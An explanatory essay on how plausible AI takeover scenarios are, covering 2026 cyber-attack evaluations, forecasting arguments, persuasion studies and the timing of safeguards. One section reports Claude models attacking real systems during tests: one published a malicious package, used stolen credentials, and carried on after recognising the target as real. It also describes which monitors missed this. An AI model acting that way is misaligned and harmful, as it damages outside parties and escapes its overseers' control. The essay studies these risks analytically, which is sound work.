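An AI might not have to build the robots itself. Companies want them because they would be profitable, and in Karnofsky's main scenario people spend years building robots and handing control of them to AI. This argument therefore relies on tools from the 2030s or 2040s, not only on existing ones. The assumption that people will have built them by then seems fair, but it is a forecast, and someone who insists on demonstrated capabilities could reject it.

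An AI might take control using only existing tools and rule through a human workforce, but it would need machines that nobody has built yet to do without people.

### Breaking into computers in 2026

Karnofsky and Ricón both expect a hostile AI to begin by breaking into computers, an ability AI models demonstrated in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended one. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

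AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no weaknesses planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

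The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Still, only eight months separated the two results, and in April the best model had usually failed against a much weaker network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". Since it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

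A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" category for hacking ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important real systems and exploit them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. AISI says its December result supports the rating for both models.

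Some models have also broken into real systems. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

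Anthropic had already disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It first saw them mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the environment was simulated. It later decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion.

To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

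Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies had reached real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but attacks had not risen comparably.

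Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were people using AI, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

### How far this is from a takeover

None of the Claude models was trying to gain power. Anthropic found that each was pursuing its assigned task, and found no attempts to coordinate with other agents, conceal evidence or evade oversight. Karnofsky's scenario requires AIs to do all three for months or years.

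The models also got nowhere near supporting themselves. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one, failed, and found a free email service instead. That was resourceful, but renting data centres would be much harder. The longest run lasted about 34 hours. To take over, an AI would have to keep many copies of itself running on computers whose owners want them back, recruit people who don't report it, and hold out against governments that have their own AI. Neither AISI's tests nor the incidents showed whether an AI could do any of this.

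Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Another system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An AI that set out to deceive would presumably be harder to catch than a careless one.

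Hostile AIs might also get many chances to escape, and small risks add up. But the attempts would not be independent, because people learn from failures. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic tightened its monitoring and began testing new models for the same behaviour. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

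Karnofsky expected scattered incidents in which bugs and errors led AI systems to exploit security holes, and expected people to keep using AI afterwards. Both happened, but this is only weak evidence for the rest of his scenario, because error-prone AI that never turns hostile would produce the same incidents.

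## How detail and unfamiliar technology affect belief in a takeover scenario

Readers may dismiss a takeover argument because of the example its author picks. In 2013 a doctoral student in computational materials science, writing as leplen, raised this problem on LessWrong, an online forum where people had debated AI risk for years. leplen accepted that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth by manipulating them, rigging elections and killing its enemies, but thought the argument didn't need nanotechnology and that including it made the whole case look like science fiction.

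### leplen and Yudkowsky

leplen's post, *For FAI*, mixed a complaint about physics with a complaint about readers. On physics, leplen compared building a molecular machine to making a chosen Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. (The comparison looks weaker now that the Ottawa team has put carbon atoms where it wanted them.) On readers, leplen feared that physicists, whom the movement ought to want, would see the step from "smart computer" to "nanobots" and stop reading. leplen would have done so too without having first come to like the forum's other writing.

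Yudkowsky answered the complaint about physics by pointing to Drexler's *Nanosystems* and wrote, "All of this discussion has already been done." leplen replied that the point might be settled for Yudkowsky but not for his audience. Yudkowsky objected that this changed the subject. He thought someone who says that a claim has no support, and then learns that it has a great deal, should say "oops" before discussing whether the claim is bad publicity.

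He had a point, because the post suggested that nanotechnology might be impossible, and leplen had not yet read *Nanosystems*. But the book didn't settle the matter. A participant who had tried to make a career in nanotechnology accepted Drexler's physics but said that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build nanomachines went well beyond Drexler's.

leplen's better argument was that even a true claim can be a bad example. Physicists proved decades ago that one can find the lowest energy of a system of electrons without knowing its wave function, the usual quantum description of it. A writer who mentioned this in passing, with no citation, would still lose careful readers, because they couldn't check it and would wonder what else the writer had skipped.

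Other participants defended the example. One said that people use nanotechnology as a lower bound, so the argument only requires that nanotechnology "or some other similarly powerful technologies" be possible. Another said that the example helps people who can't imagine how a computer could hurt anyone without human help. A critic replied that the Devil would do that equally well. The comparison is a little unfair, since nanotechnology, unlike the Devil, has calculations to support it, but it shows that a vivid example can persuade an audience whether or not it is true.

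A few days later, one commenter sorted the dispute into a two-by-two grid, according to whether people in the thread wanted to win support or find the truth, and whether leplen was right or wrong about nanotechnology.

| | leplen is right to dismiss nanotechnology | leplen is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Winning support | Advocates should drop it | Dropping it is harmless if the same precautions would work anyway; if not, new supporters may oppose precautions that nobody told them about |
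| Finding the truth | Somebody should show where Drexler's calculations fail | leplen's unease is not evidence, and treating it as evidence misleads people |

The commenter thought that leplen had written about how to win support, while many of the replies were about what was true. The most interesting case is an advocate who leaves out a real danger to gain supporters. For example, a government that expects an AI to rely on hacking might guard its computer networks but fail to supervise the laboratories that make proteins to order.

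### Why a detailed story seems likelier

leplen also suspected that people added nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible, even though an AI with nanotechnology is less probable than an AI with or without it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how added detail affects professional forecasters' estimates. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The invasion provides a reason for the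 suspension, which makes the suspension easier to imagine.

The same mistake may explain why AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a higher median probability for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way.

Unfamiliar details seem to have the opposite effect. leplen found the story less believable with nanotechnology in it, and by more than the improbability of that detail justified, because it threatened to discredit the parts that leplen accepted. So details may make a scenario involving hacking and bribery seem too credible, and one involving molecular machines not credible enough. The first scenario is more persuasive, but we can't infer from this how much more probable it is.

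The arithmetic for a single story is simple. Suppose a takeover scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole scenario is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

If a takeover scenario has five steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 33 percent chance of happening. A sixth step of the same likelihood lowers that to 26 percent. A reader who finds each step plausible may finish the story thinking that it will probably happen.

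With several alternative stories, people make the opposite error. If an AI has ten independent routes to power and each has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

A sceptic could correctly judge each route to takeover very unlikely and wrongly conclude that the AI has almost no chance.

Routes to power, like routes to a new technology, often share a difficult step. If ten routes all require the AI to hide its intentions for a year, and it has only a 30 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one route succeeds can't exceed 30 percent. If each route has a 5 percent chance overall, the combined chance is about 25 percent. An author who lists ten ways for an AI to win should therefore also say which steps they share.

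Yudkowsky has warned that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplies the probabilities of such stages, doubts that this method should be called a fallacy. Yudkowsky based his warning on two examples, and one of them, about freezing people to preserve them, can't be checked because it concerns the distant future. Businesses often multiply the probabilities of stages to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and their predictions are fairly accurate. However, a business can count how many visitors reach each stage, and nobody can do that for a takeover.

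One participant in the 2013 thread gave an extreme version of the argument from many routes, imagining an AI that builds machinery smaller than an atom by writing a pattern to a hard disk. The participant agreed that this was almost certainly impossible, but said there might be thousands of equally wild ideas and the AI would need only one to work. leplen compared this argument to a financial adviser who keeps recommending lottery tickets.

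Which of them is right depends on probabilities that neither knew. A thousand independent ideas with a one-in-a-million chance each give a combined chance of 0.1 percent. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the combined chance is 63 percent. Nobody can tell by intuition which of these odds such an idea has. Many of these ideas also share the premise that physicists have missed something large. leplen thought that unlikely, because theory and experiment agree on the magnetism of the electron to about twelve digits. Another participant answered that precise measurements of familiar things are weak evidence about conditions that nobody has observed.

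### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

Someone playing Go against AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the program's next move. Yudkowsky named this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People who apply the idea to takeover say we should expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals, even though we can't predict how.

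If they are right, it is a mistake to demand a believable scenario. Any scenario a person writes will probably get the moves wrong, as a beginner would when guessing AlphaGo's. Ricón suspects, in his essay on Nintil, that this idea explains why people in AI safety have written so little about how a takeover would happen. He adds that Vinge did not believe one version of it.

Ricón accepts that we should expect some surprises, but rejects the stronger claim that we can't imagine the kinds of thing an AI would do. The usual example given for that claim is that a person in the tenth century who tried to list every way to cool a room would have left out air conditioning, and might not have recognised an air conditioner on seeing one. Ricón replies that air conditioning relies on physics that nobody knew in the tenth century, whereas today we roughly know the laws of physics. He thinks it very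 unlikely that there are large undiscovered regularities that an AI could exploit.

This answers the hard-disk story well, but the Go comparison less well. Go players know all the rules of the game, and AlphaGo's moves still surprised them. Similarly, an AI bound by the laws of physics could still do things people haven't thought of. Ricón partly allows for this, and gives the example of software that passes its tests.

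He is more convincing about the broad outline. We can expect an AI to seek resources, protect itself, and begin with things it can do over the internet. Similarly, a weak chess player doesn't know how a grandmaster will attack but knows that the king is the target. People can therefore protect computers, bank accounts and factories without guessing the plan, and writing scenarios helps them decide which to protect first.

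People often compare an AI takeover to losing a game. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) ask whether people who increasingly lose games to AI would also lose to it in the real world. That depends on whether the real world resembles those games in a few respects.

A stronger player can win only from a position where winning is possible. In noughts and crosses, a genius can't beat a careful child, because correct play always leads to a draw. In chess, a grandmaster with only a king can't checkmate anyone. Ricón makes the same point about AI. A data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London might not do much better. Today's AI has a far better starting position, since it can rent computers, pay strangers and imitate a human voice.

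We also need evidence that the player is strong at this particular game. We are confident in AlphaGo because of its record, and no AI has such a record for takeover. AlphaGo practised on millions of complete games and learned from the results, but an AI can practise taking over the world only in simulations, which may be wrong.

Finally, governments can pass laws, cut off electricity and use AI of their own, whereas a Go player can't add stones to the board or unplug the opponent. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that there are many forms of power, and greater competence may not beat all the others. Another is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too, which are more capable than any individual and have not wiped us out.

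People might still lose, but the claim that "it would be like playing chess against a grandmaster" needs support, including some account of how an AI could get from its starting position to a winning one. That account is a scenario, and the argument needs one even though Vingean uncertainty means the author can't be expected to predict the details.

### Too specific or too vague

Critics therefore call a takeover argument far-fetched if it describes particular events, and empty if it says only that a much more intelligent AI would find a way. Ricón quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who complained in 2019 that most arguments of this kind relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimization power, and on toy examples that were hard to connect to anything recognisable. Six years earlier, leplen had complained that an example was too specific.

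Readers can also mistake a single vivid scenario for the whole argument. The physicist Michael Nielsen said in a 2025 talk that many people find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, and so dismiss every existential risk from AI, including the risk that people will use AI to make terrible weapons. This is a mistake in logic. If someone puts the total risk at 10 percent and one scenario accounts for one percentage point of it, rejecting that scenario should still leave about 9 percent.

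A reader who finds a fatal flaw in every one of ten takeover scenarios has some evidence against takeover in general, because people who worry about it presumably chose their best examples. An author who answers each refutation with "it was only an illustration" protects the argument from criticism but gives readers less reason to believe it.

One solution is to replace nanotechnology with something familiar. In a later online exchange, a reader suggested saying that an AI could release ten engineered pandemics a month, which goes only a little beyond existing biology. A defender of the nanotechnology example answered that pandemics wouldn't be enough for his argument, because an AI that kills the people who run its power stations needs something to replace them. Self-copying machines would be both the weapon and the replacement. He also worried that people hearing about pandemics would picture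 a film in which the heroes find a cure.

One participant was right that the two examples prove different things. Another had tried to fill the gap with a scenario involving a disease and a drug that delays it, which the AI gives only to the workers it needs. This seemed to sound less like science fiction to listeners than nanotechnology did, though the participant had tried it on fewer than ten people.

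Several short scenarios that rely on different technologies are probably better than one long one. Readers are less likely to mistake an example for the whole argument, and they can see which premises the scenarios share. An author who expects nanotechnology to matter can mention it as one possibility. This is more honest than leaving it out, and readers are less likely to reject the argument than if everything depended on nanotechnology.

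### Two scenarios from 2025

Two widely read works from 2025 differ sharply in how much detail they give. The AI Futures Project's scenario describes events month by month, while Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues mainly for a general conclusion.

*AI 2027* aims to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", even though that means describing only one of many possible futures. The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. In early 2027, companies in the story build AI as capable as human experts and use it to automate AI research. By the end of that year they have superintelligence, which the summary describes as superhuman at strategy, hacking and developing weapons.

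In one of the scenario's two endings, America and China race each other, and an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The AI is far more advanced than any that exists today, but its weapons are mostly extensions of familiar ones.

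Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes this passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) and argues that the attack might well fail. His main objection is that the scenario gives the leading AI "godlike" powers without letting everyone else's defences improve at the same pace, not that the weapons are impossible. He adds that his arguments become stronger if AI takes longer to arrive. A scenario that gives an AI a century's worth of new weapons has the same problem on a larger scale.

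Another critic found the story too smooth. Any period of thirty months may include a war, a trade dispute or a scandal that removes an important executive, and such events are more likely to slow AI down than to speed it up. But adding a particular war, or any other specific surprise, would have made the story less probable, even if it made the course of events more realistic.

Readers also mistook the dates in *AI 2027* for a forecast, but its authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than the story's. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by MIRI, the reviewer considered the ending in which everyone dies the only realistic one.

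Readers also disagreed about the style of AI 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the work "undeniably vivid" and said parts reminded him of a thriller. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* suggested that it could be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommended both readings. A co-author replied in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had missed the research supplements, which made it more than a "cool story".

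One clear benefit of the detail was that people could say exactly where they disagreed. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt called the forecasts "way off" and published a competing set. We will know within months whether the claim about expert-level AI in early 2027 was right.

People may read too much into either result. In the five-step example above, learning that the first step has happened raises the probability of the whole story only from 33 to 41 percent. If the first step is late, the others may still follow. Early steps about AI progress are also quite unlike a final step in which an AI defeats every government, so correctly predicting the early steps is weak evidence about the final one.

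*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies much less on dates or particular machines than *AI 2027* does. The book includes a story in which an escaped AI spreads an engineered disease, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as an illustration, so critics can't refute the argument by finding a weak step in the story. Barnett and colleagues complained instead that the argument was unfalsifiable. *AI 2027* drew the opposite kind of objection, to its specifics, which is easier to settle.

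### What happens when people hear these arguments

Experiments can show how such messages affect an audience, but not whether the messages are true. The largest were three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits. A control group read none.

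Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this result. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

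This is evidence against Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie's worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi did not study whether such talk takes up lawmakers' time or charities' money, where attention to one problem is more likely to leave less for another.

A longer and more personal encounter seems to have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the book and then answered objections. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered their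 estimates and none raised them.

Soares was also a co-author of the study, which had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Two experts are too few to support a conclusion about the difference between newcomers and experts.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views, and found little immediate effect. The study also gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. A frightening text can apparently make people more negative about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the danger it describes.

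Katja Grace and Nathan Young came closest to comparing different arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their main poll, in which each person gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new probability. After reading, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

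Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as dangerous tools or very fast change, raised estimates more than arguments about hostile new agents. This fits leplen's view that familiar dangers persuade better. However, people rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. This result is a good reason not to trust the rest of the ranking very far, and Grace called the poll "small and scrappy".

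Persuading people that a danger is real is also different from getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death and having no personal experience to compare with swarms of nanomachines taking them apart. They also expect the message "everyone dies" to put people off. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not distinguish between them. It also measured only which messages people preferred to others, so the existential risk message could have come last and still moved some people to act.

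None of these experiments compared a takeover scenario that uses existing technology with one that uses future technology. There is also little evidence about experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, notes that nobody had data on which safety arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two groups could read stories of the same length, with the same AI and the same ending, but in one the AI would use hacking and hired helpers and in the other it would use molecular machines. Each person would then estimate the chance of that story happening and the chance of takeover by any means, and say how much the government should do about the risk. The estimate for takeover by any means matters most, because the molecular machines story ought to seem less likely than the other but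 shouldn't make takeover in general seem less likely.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

16*σ*² / *d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's estimates and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If *σ* is 25 percentage points, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of five points. A difference as small as the average change in Grace and Young's poll would take about 5,900. The researchers should also recruit physicists and chemists separately, since leplen's prediction was about them, and a sample of the general public would include too few to test it.

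## How early to prepare, and how far ahead rules look

Someone can believe a danger is real and still see no reason to work on it yet. Whether to start now depends largely on how long the protection takes to put in place. A town that can build a flood wall in two years can wait for signs that the river is changing, but if the wall takes twenty years, the town has to decide on much weaker evidence.

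### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a rule for preparing for quantum computers that could break much of the encryption on the internet. This encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but that a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one that large, but Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that people need to replace the encryption before one exists, and sooner still if it protects long-lived secrets.

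The rule that bears his name compares three lengths of time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break it. People need to act now if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The first term is there because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs ten years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 20 years. A record encrypted the old way in year 10 should stay secret until year 35, but the eavesdropper can read it from year 20. The hospital should have started changing its systems 15 years ago.

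The second term can also be large. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that a company can dismiss a corrupt employee, remove malware or patch a bug soon after finding the problem, but replacing cryptography takes years. The American standards agency NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. Choosing the new methods therefore took nearly eight years, and most organisations had not yet begun to install them.

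Mosca didn't know *z*, the time until a quantum computer could break widely used encryption. In 2015 he estimated a one-in-seven chance that one would break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. The case for starting early didn't depend on the computer arriving by 2026, so the six-in-seven chance that it wouldn't was a poor reason to delay.

For most AI safeguards the first term disappears, so the rule is to start if the lead time is longer than the time left. But some decisions about AI do have lasting effects, like the hospital's old records. Suppose a government wants AI chips that report their location, and needs five years to design them and require their use. If chips sold in the meantime stay useful for six years, people could use them to get around the rule until 11 years from now. A model that anyone can download may stay in use even longer.

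### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows *z* for an AI takeover, so the inequality can't give a yes or no. It can still show which part of the future matters to the decision.

Suppose a safeguard takes 15 years and a government is choosing between starting now and starting in ten years. If the danger arrives in year 12, both plans are too late. If it arrives in year 40, both are in time. Starting now makes a difference only if the danger arrives between years 15 and 25. For a lead time of *y* years and a delay of *d* years, the chance that the delay matters is

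P(*y* < *T* ≤ *y* + *d*),

where *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives.

The table gives this chance for a ten-year delay, assuming that the danger is real and has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. For someone whose median date is *m* years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*).

| Median date of the danger | Chance that the delay matters if the safeguard takes 2 years | If it takes 15 years |
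|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 57% | 9% |
| 10 years away | 44% | 18% |
| 20 years away | 27% | 17% |
| 50 years away | 13% | 11% |
| 150 years away | 4% | 4% |

People who expect the danger in five years and people who expect it in 50 have almost equally strong reasons to start the slow safeguard now, because the first group thinks that safeguard will probably be ready too late. They disagree far more about the quick safeguard. Even a fierce disagreement about dates can therefore make little difference to some of the decisions that depend on them.

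The bottom row comes from the assumption that even a danger with a distant median date might arrive early. Someone certain that nothing would happen for a century would put zero in both columns. So the figures depend on the sceptic's confidence as well as the sceptic's best guess.

These percentages still have to be multiplied by the chance that the danger is real and the chance that the safeguard would stop it. If those chances are 10 percent and 20 percent, 17 percent falls to about 0.3 percent. That could justify a modest research programme against a catastrophe, but it would be a weak reason to close an industry. The edges of the window are also less sharp than in the formula, because a half-finished safeguard may be of some use and a government that has already started can speed up its work.

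The window partly determines how far ahead a safety argument should look. If only a 15-year programme can protect people against a technology, and the government can reconsider in ten years, then the government needs to look about 25 years ahead. A technology that will arrive in 150 years is no reason to start that programme today.

But a horizon of 100 to 200 years usually means the distance at today's pace of research, so the technology could arrive much sooner. If AI began to speed up research tenfold a decade from now, a technology 150 years away would arrive in 24 years, just inside the window. With only a twofold speed-up, it would fall far outside. A planner who has never thought about AI-driven research would leave the technology out of the plan in both cases.

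### The case for waiting

Work that starts early may protect people against the wrong thing. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, changing the technology has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). He gave the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

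Collingridge wanted people to prefer technologies and policies that they could easily correct after finding a mistake, rather than rely on better prediction. This is good advice for most of what governments do about AI, and it is a reason against any early rule that would be hard to repeal. It helps less with an AI takeover, because people would no longer have the power to correct the mistake. Applying his advice to that risk would mean protecting the means of correction, such as the ability to switch systems off, while they still work.

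In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies a similar idea to the choice of when to do research. He compares our view of the future to nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe might learn afterwards that another danger was more pressing, that laws would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same person working later would know better what to work on.

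Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Other early work, particularly recruiting people or finding out that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, might be worth ten times as much as late work. An hour of movement-building could produce a hundred hours of labour later. These figures are guesses with no calculation behind them, but the distinction is useful because training people who understand AI is much less likely to become useless than designing a safeguard for one kind of machine.

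Ord made an exception for work that has to happen in sequence. Nobody can build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and hiring more builders doesn't change that. If safety research needs a long sequence of discoveries, somebody has to start well before the deadline. He was least certain about this point because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years.

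The research on AIXI that Muehlhauser and Hibbard described in 2014 is a fair test of Ord's warning. AI companies later built language models, which work very differently, and most of the remedies that researchers proposed for AIXI-like agents don't carry over directly. The general idea that a machine should learn from evidence what people want has lasted better, since companies now train models partly on people's judgements of their answers.

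Cryptographers also spent years of early work on a scheme that proved unusable. SIKE, a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, had survived several years of NIST's competition when two researchers broke it in 2022, using about an hour of computing on a single processor core. Because the competition had started early, they found the flaw before the world depended on SIKE, while there was still time to use something else.

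### Why an unlikely early danger may deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that people in the present have an advantage over everyone later, because only they can work on making AI safe if it arrives early. Many others will have time to do that work if it arrives late.

He compared the value of an extra hour of work on two problems. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the other, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so an extra hour is worth less if other people are going to do a great deal. The first model multiplies three ratios, for which he collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

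- the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI, with a median of 0.22
- how well aimed present work would be for early AI compared with late AI, with a median of 1.5
- the total work people would ever do on late AI divided by the total for early AI, with a median of 10.

The product is 3.3, so an hour of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour on late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

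His second model assumes instead that work done now attracts more work later, and that the effect keeps growing. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that early AI had received a third as much work as late AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, the work on late AI was worth about 1.5 times as much as the work on early AI.

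Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were very uncertain, though. The first model gives about an eighth with the lowest estimate for every ratio, and about 150 with the highest. He cautiously concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

The first ratio has probably changed most since 2015. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other estimates stayed the same, both models would favour work on early AI, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the other estimates have probably changed too, since far more people now work on AI safety and many of them expect AI soon.

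Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social reason for neglecting early dangers. Suppose a danger has a 1 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. In the other 99 percent of cases, people will look back and think it was never going to happen, and anyone who spent a career preparing for it will look foolish. Looking foolish afterward is very weak evidence about whether the preparation was a good bet.

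More recent work on timing leans towards acting sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when charitable funders should spend and concludes that they should probably spend more now. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, so people should plan a portfolio of work together. A group can prepare for several dates at once in a way that a single researcher can't.

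### Nuclear waste and the next million years

Some regulators already look much further ahead than anyone in the AI debate. In the 1980s, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later had to decide how long the waste must stay safe.

The first version of the rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), capped a nearby resident's radiation dose at 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. That is about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. The agency thought projections beyond that period were too uncertain to support a decision. But the Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, estimated that most of the radioactive material wouldn't reach populated areas within 10,000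 years, so the test would have ended before the time when harm was most likely.

The agency had met the same difficulty in the 1980s, when it compared possible sites over 1,000 years. That short horizon reduced the uncertainty, but every site seemed to hold the waste about equally well, so the comparison couldn't help anyone choose.

In 2004 a federal court threw out the 10,000-year cutoff because Congress had told EPA to follow the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had found no scientific basis for it. EPA's revised rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), keeps the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and adds a limit of 100 millirem from then up to a million years.

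Yet the same regulations forbid the Department of Energy from predicting what people will be able to do. According to the text on the legal website FindLaw, the department "should not project changes in society", human biology, knowledge or technology, and must assume they all stay as they are on the day it applies for a licence. It must still model changes in geology, water movement and climate, using cautious but reasonable assumptions.

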